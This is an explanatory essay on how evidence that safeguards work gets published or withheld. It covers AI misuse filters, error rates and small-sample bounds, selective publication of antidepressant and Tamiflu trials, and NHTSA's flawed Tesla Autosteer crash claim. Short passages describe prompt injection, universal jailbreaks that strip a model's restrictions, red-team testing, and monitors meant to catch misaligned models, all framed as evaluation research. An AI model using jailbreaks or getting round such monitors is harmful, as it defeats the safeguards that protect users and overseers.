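# Publishing the evidence that deployed safety measures work, in AI and other regulated technologies

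## What counts as evidence that a safety measure works, and who holds it

A safeguard, or safety measure, is something that a company or public agency adds to a product or system to prevent harm. Examples include smoke alarms, airport body scanners, lane-keeping aids in cars, and the filters that stop an AI chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. Organisations that deploy safeguards usually test them. A validation study is a planned test of whether a safeguard does what its maker claims, with a stated method, sample and outcome. Efficacy evidence is the data, from such studies or from actual use, on how much a safeguard reduces a particular harm under stated conditions.

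Whoever runs a test normally keeps the results and decides, within the law, who else may read them. Drug companies, carmakers and security agencies have argued with researchers over that decision for decades, and AI developers now do too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in what anyone knows about how AI safeguards perform in real use, partly because developers build and release models so fast that realistic testing is difficult.

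### Existing, operating, reducing harm

A company that says its filter works may mean that the filter exists, that it operates as designed, or that it reduces harm. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), guidance from the US standards institute on securing computer systems, distinguishes these claims. Assessors have to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

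An engineer can prove that a filter exists by showing that it runs for every customer and in every version of the product. Showing that it works as designed requires a validation study, in which testers feed it harmful and harmless requests and count its mistakes. The study doesn't show whether the filter reduces harm, because that depends on what real users do after it blocks them. A filter with an excellent score can still prevent no harm if the people it blocks find the same instructions in a library or get them from a competitor's model.

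Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in a voluntary international reporting scheme on AI. Few of the 20 disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real outcomes.

Nobody can wait for rare catastrophes to happen and count them, so developers have to argue from test results to a conclusion about harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, under which the argument must hold "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot on the developer's own website therefore does not cover a copy that anyone can download and alter. Aviation and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases, but whether safety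 cases suit general-purpose AI is still disputed.

### What "95% effective" leaves out

Three quantities describe how a filter performs. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases it examines that are harmful.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It checks 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

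| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9.95 million |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

The phrase "95% effective" describes only the harmful requests, and only as a percentage. It leaves out that five harmful requests got through, which may be tolerable if the harm is an insult but not if it is a usable recipe for a nerve agent. It also leaves out the 50,000 false alarms. Only about one flag in 527 is correct, so staff who spent a minute on each flag would work about 835 hours to find 95 harmful requests. A company that blocks flagged requests automatically avoids that work but refuses 50,000 legitimate requests. Readers can't work any of this out from the phrase alone, because the base rate is missing too.

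Reporting overall accuracy instead does not help much. The same filter classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly.

When the harmful case is very rare, the trustworthiness of a flag depends mostly on the false positive rate. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never flags a healthy person, every positive result is true. If it flags 1 healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are true. Lowering the share of sick people it detects from 100% to 90% only reduces that figure to 4.5%. The detection rate still determines how many harmful cases are missed, but a developer that publishes it alone leaves out the false positive rate, which is needed to judge whether flags are reliable enough to act on.

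### A perfect record, and how long it is

When a validation study finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests the developer ran. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting zero complications in series of more than 30 patients.

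The bounds are often uncomfortably high. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitors and sees no harm in the first 100. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. The medical test in *The First Positive* had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, but if its false positive rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, fewer than 2% of its positive results would be true.

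Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocked every harmful request in testing. If there were 60 requests, the bound is 5%, and the filter may be no better than the one in the table. A filter that misses 5% of harmful requests has nearly a one in twenty chance of blocking all 60 in a round, and over twenty rounds it is more likely than not to do so at least once. Publishing only that round would be selective publication, which means releasing favourable results more often, or more fully, than unfavourable ones. Readers therefore need to know the total number of tests, including those from rounds that went badly.

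Drug safety specialists use the rule routinely; according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked, since a study with poor detection will also report none.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the safeguard will meet later. But attackers, unlike diseases, study the test and learn from it. Even an attacker who learned nothing would have a 40% chance of getting past a filter that misses 5% of attempts if they made ten independent attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time at prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material an AI model reads.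 One discovery can also spread. A universal jailbreak is a simple recipe that rewords any forbidden question so that the model answers as if it had no restrictions. Once somebody posts one online, the failure rate among people who use it can go from near zero to near 100%, however low 3/n was at release.

When a safeguard faces adversaries, the number of tests matters less than who did the testing. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the safeguard fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording how many harmful requests each tester gets answered as a function of the hours spent trying. Its argument depends on testers who are on average more competent than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and good reason to try hard. It also depends on testing continuing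 after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise recommends regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can undo a safeguard that was robust at launch.

### Before and after the safeguard

A low rate of harmful answers does not by itself show that a safeguard works, because the model might not have been able to give harmful answers anyway. Developers therefore distinguish between pre-mitigation results, which come from testing an AI model before they add safeguards, and post-mitigation results, which come from testing it afterwards. If a model with safeguards gives dangerous help in 2% of trials, the safeguards had a large effect if the rate was 60% without them, but very little if it was 3%. The pre-mitigation result also indicates how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used both terms in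 the first version of its policy on catastrophic risk.

Clymer and colleagues show how to get from the two sets of results to a claim about harm. Their hypothetical developer first estimates the risk without the AI model, based on how long an attack would take a novice and how many novices would put in the time. It then repeats the estimate for novices who have the unprotected model, which saves them time. Next it adds back the time that red-teamers needed to get round the safeguards and recalculates the risk. The product's added risk is this result minus the risk without the model. The method usefully exposes every step to criticism, but some of its inputs are surveyed expert judgements, and the final figure can be no more reliable than those.

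### Degrees of publication

Publication is a matter of degree. For the filter in the example, the options look roughly like this.

| Degree | What readers get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | Nothing | Nothing |
| Headline claim | "95% effective" | Almost nothing |
| Summary | Both error rates and a sentence on method | Whether the errors would be tolerable at a base rate they supply themselves |
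| Full report | The test design, number of tests, testers' skill and hours, and all failures by type | Whether the method supports the claim |
| Underlying data | Every test request, with the filter's decision and the correct answer | The calculations, the labels and any alternative analysis |
| Controlled access to the data | The same data, for approved people under agreed conditions | The same, but everyone else must rely on those people |

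Most public claims are near the top of the table. In 2017, a US regulator stated that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the carmaker installed Autosteer, its lane-keeping aid. Most people encountered this as a headline claim. System cards, which AI developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards, usually give more detail than a summary but less than a full report. Redacting passages before publication can reduce a full report to a summary.

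A single sentence giving the two error rates, the number of tests and the base rate would supply most of what the headline "95% effective" leaves out.

### From the developer to the public

At least some of a developer's staff see all the evidence about its safeguards, and others see less. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on severe risks, staff choose a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and a threshold. Their findings go into a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. An internal group of senior staff reads the report and advises the company's leadership, and other employees may request a summary. OpenAI publishes information about the safeguards on models that cross a "High" capability threshold, but may redact or summarise it to protect intellectual property or safety.

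Outsiders may not learn what result would have counted as a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commended OpenAI for describing efficacy assessments at all, but objected that they were only "potential" ones. It also asked OpenAI to specify what evidence would suffice for its safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. One of OpenAI's sample assessments calls for monitors with "a high recall rate", meaning that they miss few of the cases they are meant to catch, but gives no figure.

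A regulator that can demand evidence will often see more than the public does. The law lets it withhold some of what it receives as confidential business information, to prevent competitive harm to the company. The AI Security Institute accepts a similar division for AI safeguards. It says developers need not share commercially sensitive details with every party, but should show third parties their justification for relying on the safeguards and perhaps publish a redacted version.

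In external review, people outside the organisation examine unpublished evidence and then publish a judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations to do this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will receive such things as source code, training and evaluation data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the review teams and can choose which staff they speak to.

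One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the work's conditions and limits publicly as essential. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can assess. The public could therefore receive a conclusion, little of the evidence for it and a frank account of what is missing. That is much better than a headline claim, but readers would still have to trust Apollo.

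### Why publish, and why not

One reason to publish test results is that the organisation holding them has an interest in how they look. Outsiders who have the method and the data can find errors that the organisation missed or preferred not to find, buyers can compare products, and the people who bear the risk can judge it for themselves. But a list of successful attacks would help the next attacker, and a secret test set loses much of its value once developers can train on it. Good tests are also expensive, so a company that must share them with rivals has less reason to run them, and one that expects a scandal over every unfavourable figure may decide not to test at all. Some data would expose the people who took part in the tests. Figures can also mislead without context, for example if a newspaper reported 50,000 false alarms without mentioning the 10 million requests. How far the reasons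 for and against publishing conflict depends on what is published. The transcript of a successful attack helps both critics and attackers, while the number of tests and the hours red-teamers spent would help critics far more, though security agencies often withhold even a failure rate.

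## How favourable results get published and unfavourable ones do not

A company that dislikes the result of a safeguard test can usually keep quiet about it, but a well-known argument in economics says this should do the company little good. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that buyers who know a seller has a test result will read silence as bad news. Sellers who foresee this will publish nearly everything, even if no law requires it, in a process economists call unravelling.

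### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose five companies sell filters that block harmful requests. Each has tested its own, and the filters catch 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% of those requests. Buyers know that these are the five results but not which company got which, and they pay more for a filter they expect to catch more. A company can publish its result or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one because buyers would check.

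If no company publishes its results, buyers expect every filter to catch 70%, the average of the five. That helps the company whose filter catches 50%, but the companies at 90% and 80% look worse than they are, so they publish. Buyers then expect less of the companies that haven't published, which gives the best of those a reason to publish too.

| Results of the companies still silent | What buyers expect of them | Who gains by publishing |
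|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70% | The companies at 90 and 80 |
| 70, 60, 50 | 60% | The company at 70 |
| 60, 50 | 55% | The company at 60 |
| 50 | 50% | Nobody |

By the end, a company that stays silent reveals that it has the worst filter as surely as if it had published its results. Real companies wouldn't have to go through the rounds one at a time, because each could work out in advance how they would end.

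The argument only works if publishing does the company almost no harm. If the harm were equivalent to losing 6 percentage points, perhaps because the report would help competitors, the company at 60% would lose more than the 5 points it gained, and would stay silent. The argument also requires buyers to agree on what a good result is. Even when buyers can check every figure, the seller chooses which figures to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower total cost over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose the comparison.

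### Why companies stay silent anyway

Buyers in the example know that every company has a result, but in practice outsiders often don't know whether anyone ran a test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) is about managers who withhold information whose release would move the share price but not change the company's future earnings, so fear of helping competitors can't explain their silence. Dye's explanation was that investors can't tell whether the manager has anything to withhold.

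Now suppose there are five more companies that never tested their filters. Their filters also catch 70% on average, but the companies can't prove that they have no result. The companies at 90, 80 and 70% still publish, while those at 60 and 50% stay silent, as do the five untested ones. The seven silent companies' filters catch about 66% on average, so buyers expect that of any silent company. Although no company has lied and the buyers have reasoned correctly, they overestimate the worst filter by 16 points and underestimate the untested ones by an average of 4, because they can't tell which silent companies are hiding a result.

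A developer that publishes only its best round of tests benefits in the same way.

Real readers also reason less well than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments with a game in which one player has private information and decides whether to show it to another, who then acts. Players showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. The players who withheld information had mostly predicted this. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

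The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. This matters for safeguards because their users get very little feedback. Someone whose smoke alarm has never gone off, for example, has learned almost nothing about whether it would go off in a fire.

Expertise doesn't remove Dye's problem, though professional buyers may be harder to fool than players in an experiment. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models investors who have private information of their own, and the manager still discloses only sufficiently favourable news. When these investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, the shares can trade above the value of the company's expected cash flows.

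A column on the economics site VoxEU argued that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". This would help with the mistake that Jin and colleagues observed. A public list of every test, made before anyone knows the results, would help with Dye's problem as well, because readers could see which results were missing.

### How selection inflates an effect

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called selective publication the "file drawer problem", which is still its best-known name. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which there is no effect and journals contain only the 5% of studies that found one by chance. In less extreme cases the effect is real but looks larger than it is, and a formula gives the size of the exaggeration.

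A trial estimates the true effect with some random error, and the standard error measures how large that error typically is. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose that estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that only significant results in the treatment's favour reach print. The average published estimate is then

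true effect + standard error × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = 1.96 − (true effect / standard error).

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of a, which is the share of trials that reach significance.

If the true effect is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.15, then a is 1.96 − 1.33, or about 0.63. The height of the curve there is about 0.328 and the area to the right is about 0.265, so the ratio is about 1.235. Multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.185, so the published average is about 0.385, nearly double the true effect. An estimate has to exceed 0.294 to be significant, so no published estimate could have matched the true effect.

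| True effect | Standard error | Share of trials published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 2.5% | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 27% | 0.385 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 92% | 0.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |

The first two rows are worrying because a treatment that does nothing and one that does some good have almost the same published record. A reader could tell them apart only by knowing how many trials went unpublished. More published trials of the same size wouldn't help, because their average would converge on the wrong number. Larger trials do help. In a trial that compares two equal groups, a standard error of 0.15 corresponds to about 180 people and one of 0.05 to about 1,600.

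### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

To measure selective publication, researchers need a record of the trials that weren't published. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, keeps such a record. Companies must register every trial they intend to use in support of an application to the agency, state beforehand how they will measure and analyse the outcomes, and then report the results they got using those methods.

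*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with published journal articles. Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA, and Rosenthal was one of his co-authors. The team collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. When they found none, they asked the manufacturer, sending a certified letter with a deadline as a last resort.

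Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Their update has the same main title as the earlier paper, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

| Trials, by the FDA's judgement | Total | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
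|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drugs, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The published articles on the older drugs covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to be positive. The FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials to be positive. Eleven of the published trials had failed on the outcome that the company chose in advance, but the articles presented another, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the eleven articles left out the failed outcome.

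Turner and colleagues expressed each drug's benefit as the difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect on this scale and 0.5 is a medium one. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journal articles overstated the benefit by about a third. More than half of the gap came from leaving trials unpublished. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The rest of the gap came from how the articles reported the published trials.

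The selection formula gives a similar result. The median older trial had about 148 patients, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.165. If the true effect is 0.31, the formula predicts that 47% of trials would have significant results, with an average effect of 0.45. The comparison is crude, since trials varied in size and many tested several doses, but it suggests that a preference for significant results is enough to cause a distortion of about this size.

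Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all of its trials, but including the unpublished results changes how the benefit compares with the side effects and the cost. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, points out that four of the 12 drugs have an effect size above 0.5 in the published literature, but none does in the FDA's files. A British health institute had suggested 0.5 as the threshold for a clinically important effect, though Ioannidis accepts that any such threshold is arbitrary.

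The newer drugs have a better record. Companies and researchers reported 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials faithfully, compared with 3 of 36 for the older drugs (4 of 37 by the later paper's count). The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an exaggeration of 0.05, down from 0.10. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues included only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but that analysis favours the doses that did well.

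The articles agreed with the FDA on every trial of the two most recent drugs, but not of the other two. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, but journals published only two, both positive. The other five had all failed. The makers of desvenlafaxine left one failed trial unpublished and combined two others in a single article, which used a different method of dealing with patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. The disappointing results of the individual trials began on the fifth page of the article's results section.

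In the years between the two groups of drugs, journals and then US law began to require companies to register their trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway. Trials had also become about three times as large. By the selection formula, larger trials alone would reduce the exaggeration even if companies were no more candid, though they wouldn't explain why companies reported more of their failures. With only four drugs, one company's habits can also change the result a great deal.

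The FDA's files are also an imperfect standard, because they omit drugs that never won approval in the US, which presumably did worse. Ioannidis illustrates the problem with a simulation in which companies test a drug with a true effect of 0.20 in 40 countries, running five small trials in each. Only the countries where the five trials average at least 0.20 approve it. If individual trials vary with a standard deviation of 0.40, the selection formula, adapted to that cut-off, gives an average estimated effect of about 0.34 in the approving countries. The effect is overstated in those countries' files even though every trial there is honest and on file.

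Statistical corrections are a poor substitute for the missing trials. One common check is to plot each trial's result against its precision and look for a gap where small, unfavourable trials should be. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, saw no such gap for any of the 12 older drugs, though the FDA's files show that results were missing for most of them. They then applied two more elaborate corrections to the published data, and only the FDA's data made it possible to tell which corrected estimates were accurate. One correction brought the estimate for escitalopram to 0.311, almost exactly the FDA's figure of 0.310, but lowered the estimate for mirtazapine only from 0.567 to 0.424, still well above the FDA's 0.351. The other reduced fluoxetine's effect to 0.004, although the FDA's figure was about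 0.26 and the published estimate had been close to that.

### Who keeps the results back

The antidepressant comparisons could not show whether companies failed to submit their results or journals rejected them. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the wider evidence, which mostly suggests that researchers did not submit their results. In a follow-up of studies approved by US ethics boards, journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 that remained unpublished. The medical journal JAMA accepted positive and negative manuscripts at similar rates. When researchers explained why they hadn't submitted a study, they most often mentioned negative results or a lack of interest, time or money. Many unpublished studies may therefore never have been written up, which affects the published average in the same way as hiding them would.

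Some companies did refuse to hand over data. McGauran and colleagues describe two cases from their own institute, IQWiG, which assesses treatments for Germany's public health insurance system. At least 4,600 patients had taken part in trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, but the manufacturer, Pfizer, withheld so much data that the institute could analyse only about 1,600 of them, and it declined to draw any conclusion. The maker of mirtazapine also held back reports. After the press took up both cases, the companies released most of the material. The institute changed its verdict on reboxetine to "no benefit proven" but kept its conclusion on mirtazapine. Refusing to release data is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the data are bad.

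### Tamiflu

Oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an influenza drug. Governments bought it as a safeguard for whole populations, because a vaccine would not be ready at the start of a pandemic. Patients can swallow it, whereas they have to inhale the other drug in its class. From 2003 more people began to catch H5N1 bird flu, which was killing over half of the people known to have caught it. The US alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the swine flu pandemic of 2009.

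The scientific case for the Tamiflu stockpiles depended heavily on one article. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s, most of them unpublished, and reported that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. The US health department expected Tamiflu to save lives and keep people out of hospital, and European and Australian regulators said that it reduced complications. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most and perhaps all of the official claims to the 2003 analysis.

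The FDA knew about the same ten trials and disagreed. It made Roche state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. But it never challenged the other US agencies that were making bolder claims. The FDA's view was available to any government that wanted a second opinion, but apparently few officials noticed it.

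Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar belonged to a team from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, so their account gives one side of the dispute. In 2009, while updating its review of influenza drugs, the team questioned the claim about complications and asked Roche for the trial data. Roche replied in October that another group was already working with the data. Roche then offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data and the existence of the agreement secret. They refused because nobody could have checked a review written on those terms. In December Roche publicly promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials "within the coming days".

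The reports, called clinical study reports, include the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables. They run to hundreds or thousands of pages, while a journal article might fill ten. Roche sent about 3,200 pages, which turned out to be only parts of the ten reports. Over the following year and a half it gave several reasons for not sending the rest. It said that it had to protect patients' privacy and its own intellectual property, and that some of the reviewers lacked independence and had copied journalists into their emails. It also said that the reviewers already had all the detail they needed, and that judging medicines was the job of regulators.

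The reviewers accepted that privacy was a valid concern, although redaction could address it, and that Roche was entitled to see their analysis plan before releasing the reports. They sent the plan but still didn't get the reports. Roche's reliance on regulators to support its case was weaker than it looked, since the European Medicines Agency did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

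In 2011 the Cochrane team obtained tens of thousands more pages from the European agency through a freedom-of-information request. From these and the material Roche had sent, the reviewers learned how many trials there had been, what the placebos contained, and that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published articles reported none. They also learned how Roche had decided whether to count a case of pneumonia as a complication of influenza or as an adverse event, a choice that directly affects any claim that a drug reduces complications. Doshi and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the earlier claims of effectiveness.

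### What the defenders replied

The strongest claims for Tamiflu lost much of their support, but the drug still had some benefit. Hurt and Kelly (2016), who favour keeping stockpiles, report in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that a later Cochrane analysis found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by a little less than a day. A separate analysis, which Roche funded but did not control, used data on individual patients from published and unpublished trials and found that adults with laboratory-confirmed influenza recovered in about four days instead of five when given Tamiflu.

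The Roche-funded analysis also supported part of the original claim. Among patients with confirmed influenza, doctors prescribed antibiotics for chest infections to 4.2% of those on Tamiflu and 8.7% of those on placebo. Hospitals admitted 9 of 1,591 patients on Tamiflu and 22 of 1,302 on placebo, a reduction of 63%. These results are weaker than they look, because the trials had no formal criteria for diagnosing a chest infection, and the hospital figures cover only 31 people, admitted for any reason. Hurt and Kelly find them less convincing than the results on symptoms.

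The disagreement is partly about which patients to count. Cochrane compared everyone who received the drug with everyone who received placebo, including people who had some other illness that looked like influenza. Doctors often have to prescribe before they know whether a patient has influenza, so this comparison shows what treating everyone with such symptoms would achieve. The Roche-funded analysis also looked separately at people with confirmed influenza, and found that only they benefited. It inferred that the drug acts on the virus, whereas Cochrane had argued that it has no specific antiviral effect. Limiting the comparison to confirmed cases is fair only if the drug doesn't affect who tests positive, and the Cochrane team said it needed the study reports partly to check this.

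Governments bought Tamiflu mainly to prevent deaths, but the trials provided almost no evidence on deaths because Roche had tested the drug on people with fairly mild illness. The evidence comes from observational studies, in which doctors decided whom to treat. Another analysis that Roche funded combined 78 such studies of the 2009 pandemic, with more than 29,000 patients. Adults who started treatment within 48 hours had half the odds of death of untreated adults. Records of 308 bird flu patients in 12 countries showed about the same reduction in the risk of death.

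Hurt and Kelly see no contradiction between a small benefit in mild cases and a large one in severe cases, because the virus has often peaked in otherwise healthy people by the time treatment begins, while severely ill patients carry more of it for longer. Their explanation is plausible, but observational studies can go wrong in ways randomised trials avoid. Sicker patients may be more or less likely to get the drug, and a patient who dies soon after reaching hospital has little time to benefit from it. The researchers adjusted for such differences as well as they could, and critics disputed their methods in the medical journals. Cochrane pools only randomised trials, so its review could not address deaths.

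Hurt and Kelly concluded in 2016 that hospitals should give Tamiflu to patients with confirmed influenza, and that governments should stockpile it for severe cases and distribute the stocks widely enough to reach patients quickly. Publishing Roche's trials in full could establish what they found, but not whether the drug saves lives, because they were not designed to test that. A trial comparing Tamiflu with placebo in severely ill patients could test it, but Hurt and Kelly thought this would be unethical because Tamiflu had by then become the standard treatment.

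## Test data withheld as trade secrets

The Cochrane reviewers obtained many of the Tamiflu reports by asking a regulator for its copies under a freedom-of-information law. In the US, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency refuse such a request if the records contain a company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The exemption does most harm when the agency has already used the company's data to claim publicly that a safeguard works, because people then hear the claim from an apparently neutral source and have no way to check it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, made such a claim in 2017 about Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping aid.

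### How company data become confidential

When NHTSA suspects a defect, it sends the manufacturer a list of questions. The manufacturer marks parts of its answer as confidential business information and, in an attached letter, asks the agency to keep them secret. One such letter, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), covers data on eight reported incidents. In another, from December 2025, Tesla argued that its answers might reveal how it examines incidents, learns from its cars' data and conducts customer service.

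The records then stay secret until NHTSA's chief counsel decides. Once somebody requests them, the counsel is supposed to decide within 20 working days. But missing the deadline doesn't make the records public, according to *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the Department of Justice's summary of a ruling on other Tesla records. A company can therefore keep records secret for a while just by asking, and anyone who wants them sooner has to sue.

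*Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019) reports that NHTSA fully denied about 51% of requests for records in 2017, up from 36% in 2012. People had brought 12 lawsuits for its records since 2007. Nine had ended with NHTSA having to hand records over, and three were still pending. These outcomes suggest that the agency's first answer is a poor guide to what the law protects, though they don't prove that most of the refusals were wrong, because people tend to sue when they have a good case.

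### The 40% claim

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's package of driver aids, drove under a tractor-trailer in Florida, killing the car's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its report, the agency added that the cars' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation", but it did not give the number of crashes or miles behind the rates. The press treated the figure as a vindication of Autopilot, and Tesla cited it in 2018 after another driver died.

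Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation, in which NHTSA divided the number of crashes where an airbag went off by the distance driven.

| | Airbag deployments | Miles driven | Deployments per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 86 | 64.8 million | 1.33 |
| After Autosteer | 192 | 235.9 million | 0.81 |

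NHTSA correctly calculated that the second rate is 39% lower than the first, but the figure of 64.8 million miles was wrong. No one outside the agency and Tesla found the error for almost two years.

Randy Whitfield, the statistician who runs Quality Control Systems, requested the data in February 2017. NHTSA promised a reply by mid-April but didn't send one. Whitfield sued in June, and in July the agency refused his request, saying that release was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It also claimed that the records would expose its internal deliberations, according to *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* by Safety Research & Strategies, a firm whose founder often works with Whitfield.

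In September 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to rule for either side, but she found Tesla's five arguments about competitive harm unpersuasive. She also observed, regarding the agency's deliberations, that NHTSA's investigator seemed simply to have divided airbag deployments by miles. The agency then withdrew its promise of confidentiality and released the data in November 2018, 677 days after it had published the claim. It had already backed away from the claim in May 2018, when, as Claims Journal reports, it called its comparison "cursory" and said that it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective.

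### Miles that counted as zero

To divide a car's mileage into before and after Autosteer, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it. The two readings matched, giving NHTSA the exact mileage at installation, for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars.

| Readings around installation | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before | Deployments after | Miles after |
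|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

(Another 135 cars, with even less complete records, barely affect the totals.)

If a car in the third row had a first odometer reading after installation of 6,000 miles, NHTSA counted none of the miles it had driven before Autosteer was installed. But NHTSA did count any crash in that period that set off the car's airbag. The last two rows include 18 airbag deployments from before installation with no corresponding mileage, which inflates the crash rate before Autosteer.

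The cars in the second row had driven about 59 million miles between their two readings, and NHTSA left these miles out. If 46 million of them came before installation and the rest after, the overall crash rates before and after Autosteer would be equal, even with nothing added for the third row. The true split is unknown. But Whitfield found that most of the missing miles belonged to cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA had undercounted the miles before installation much more than the miles after it.

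For the 5,714 cars with complete data, the rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles.

### Why the 59% is not the answer either

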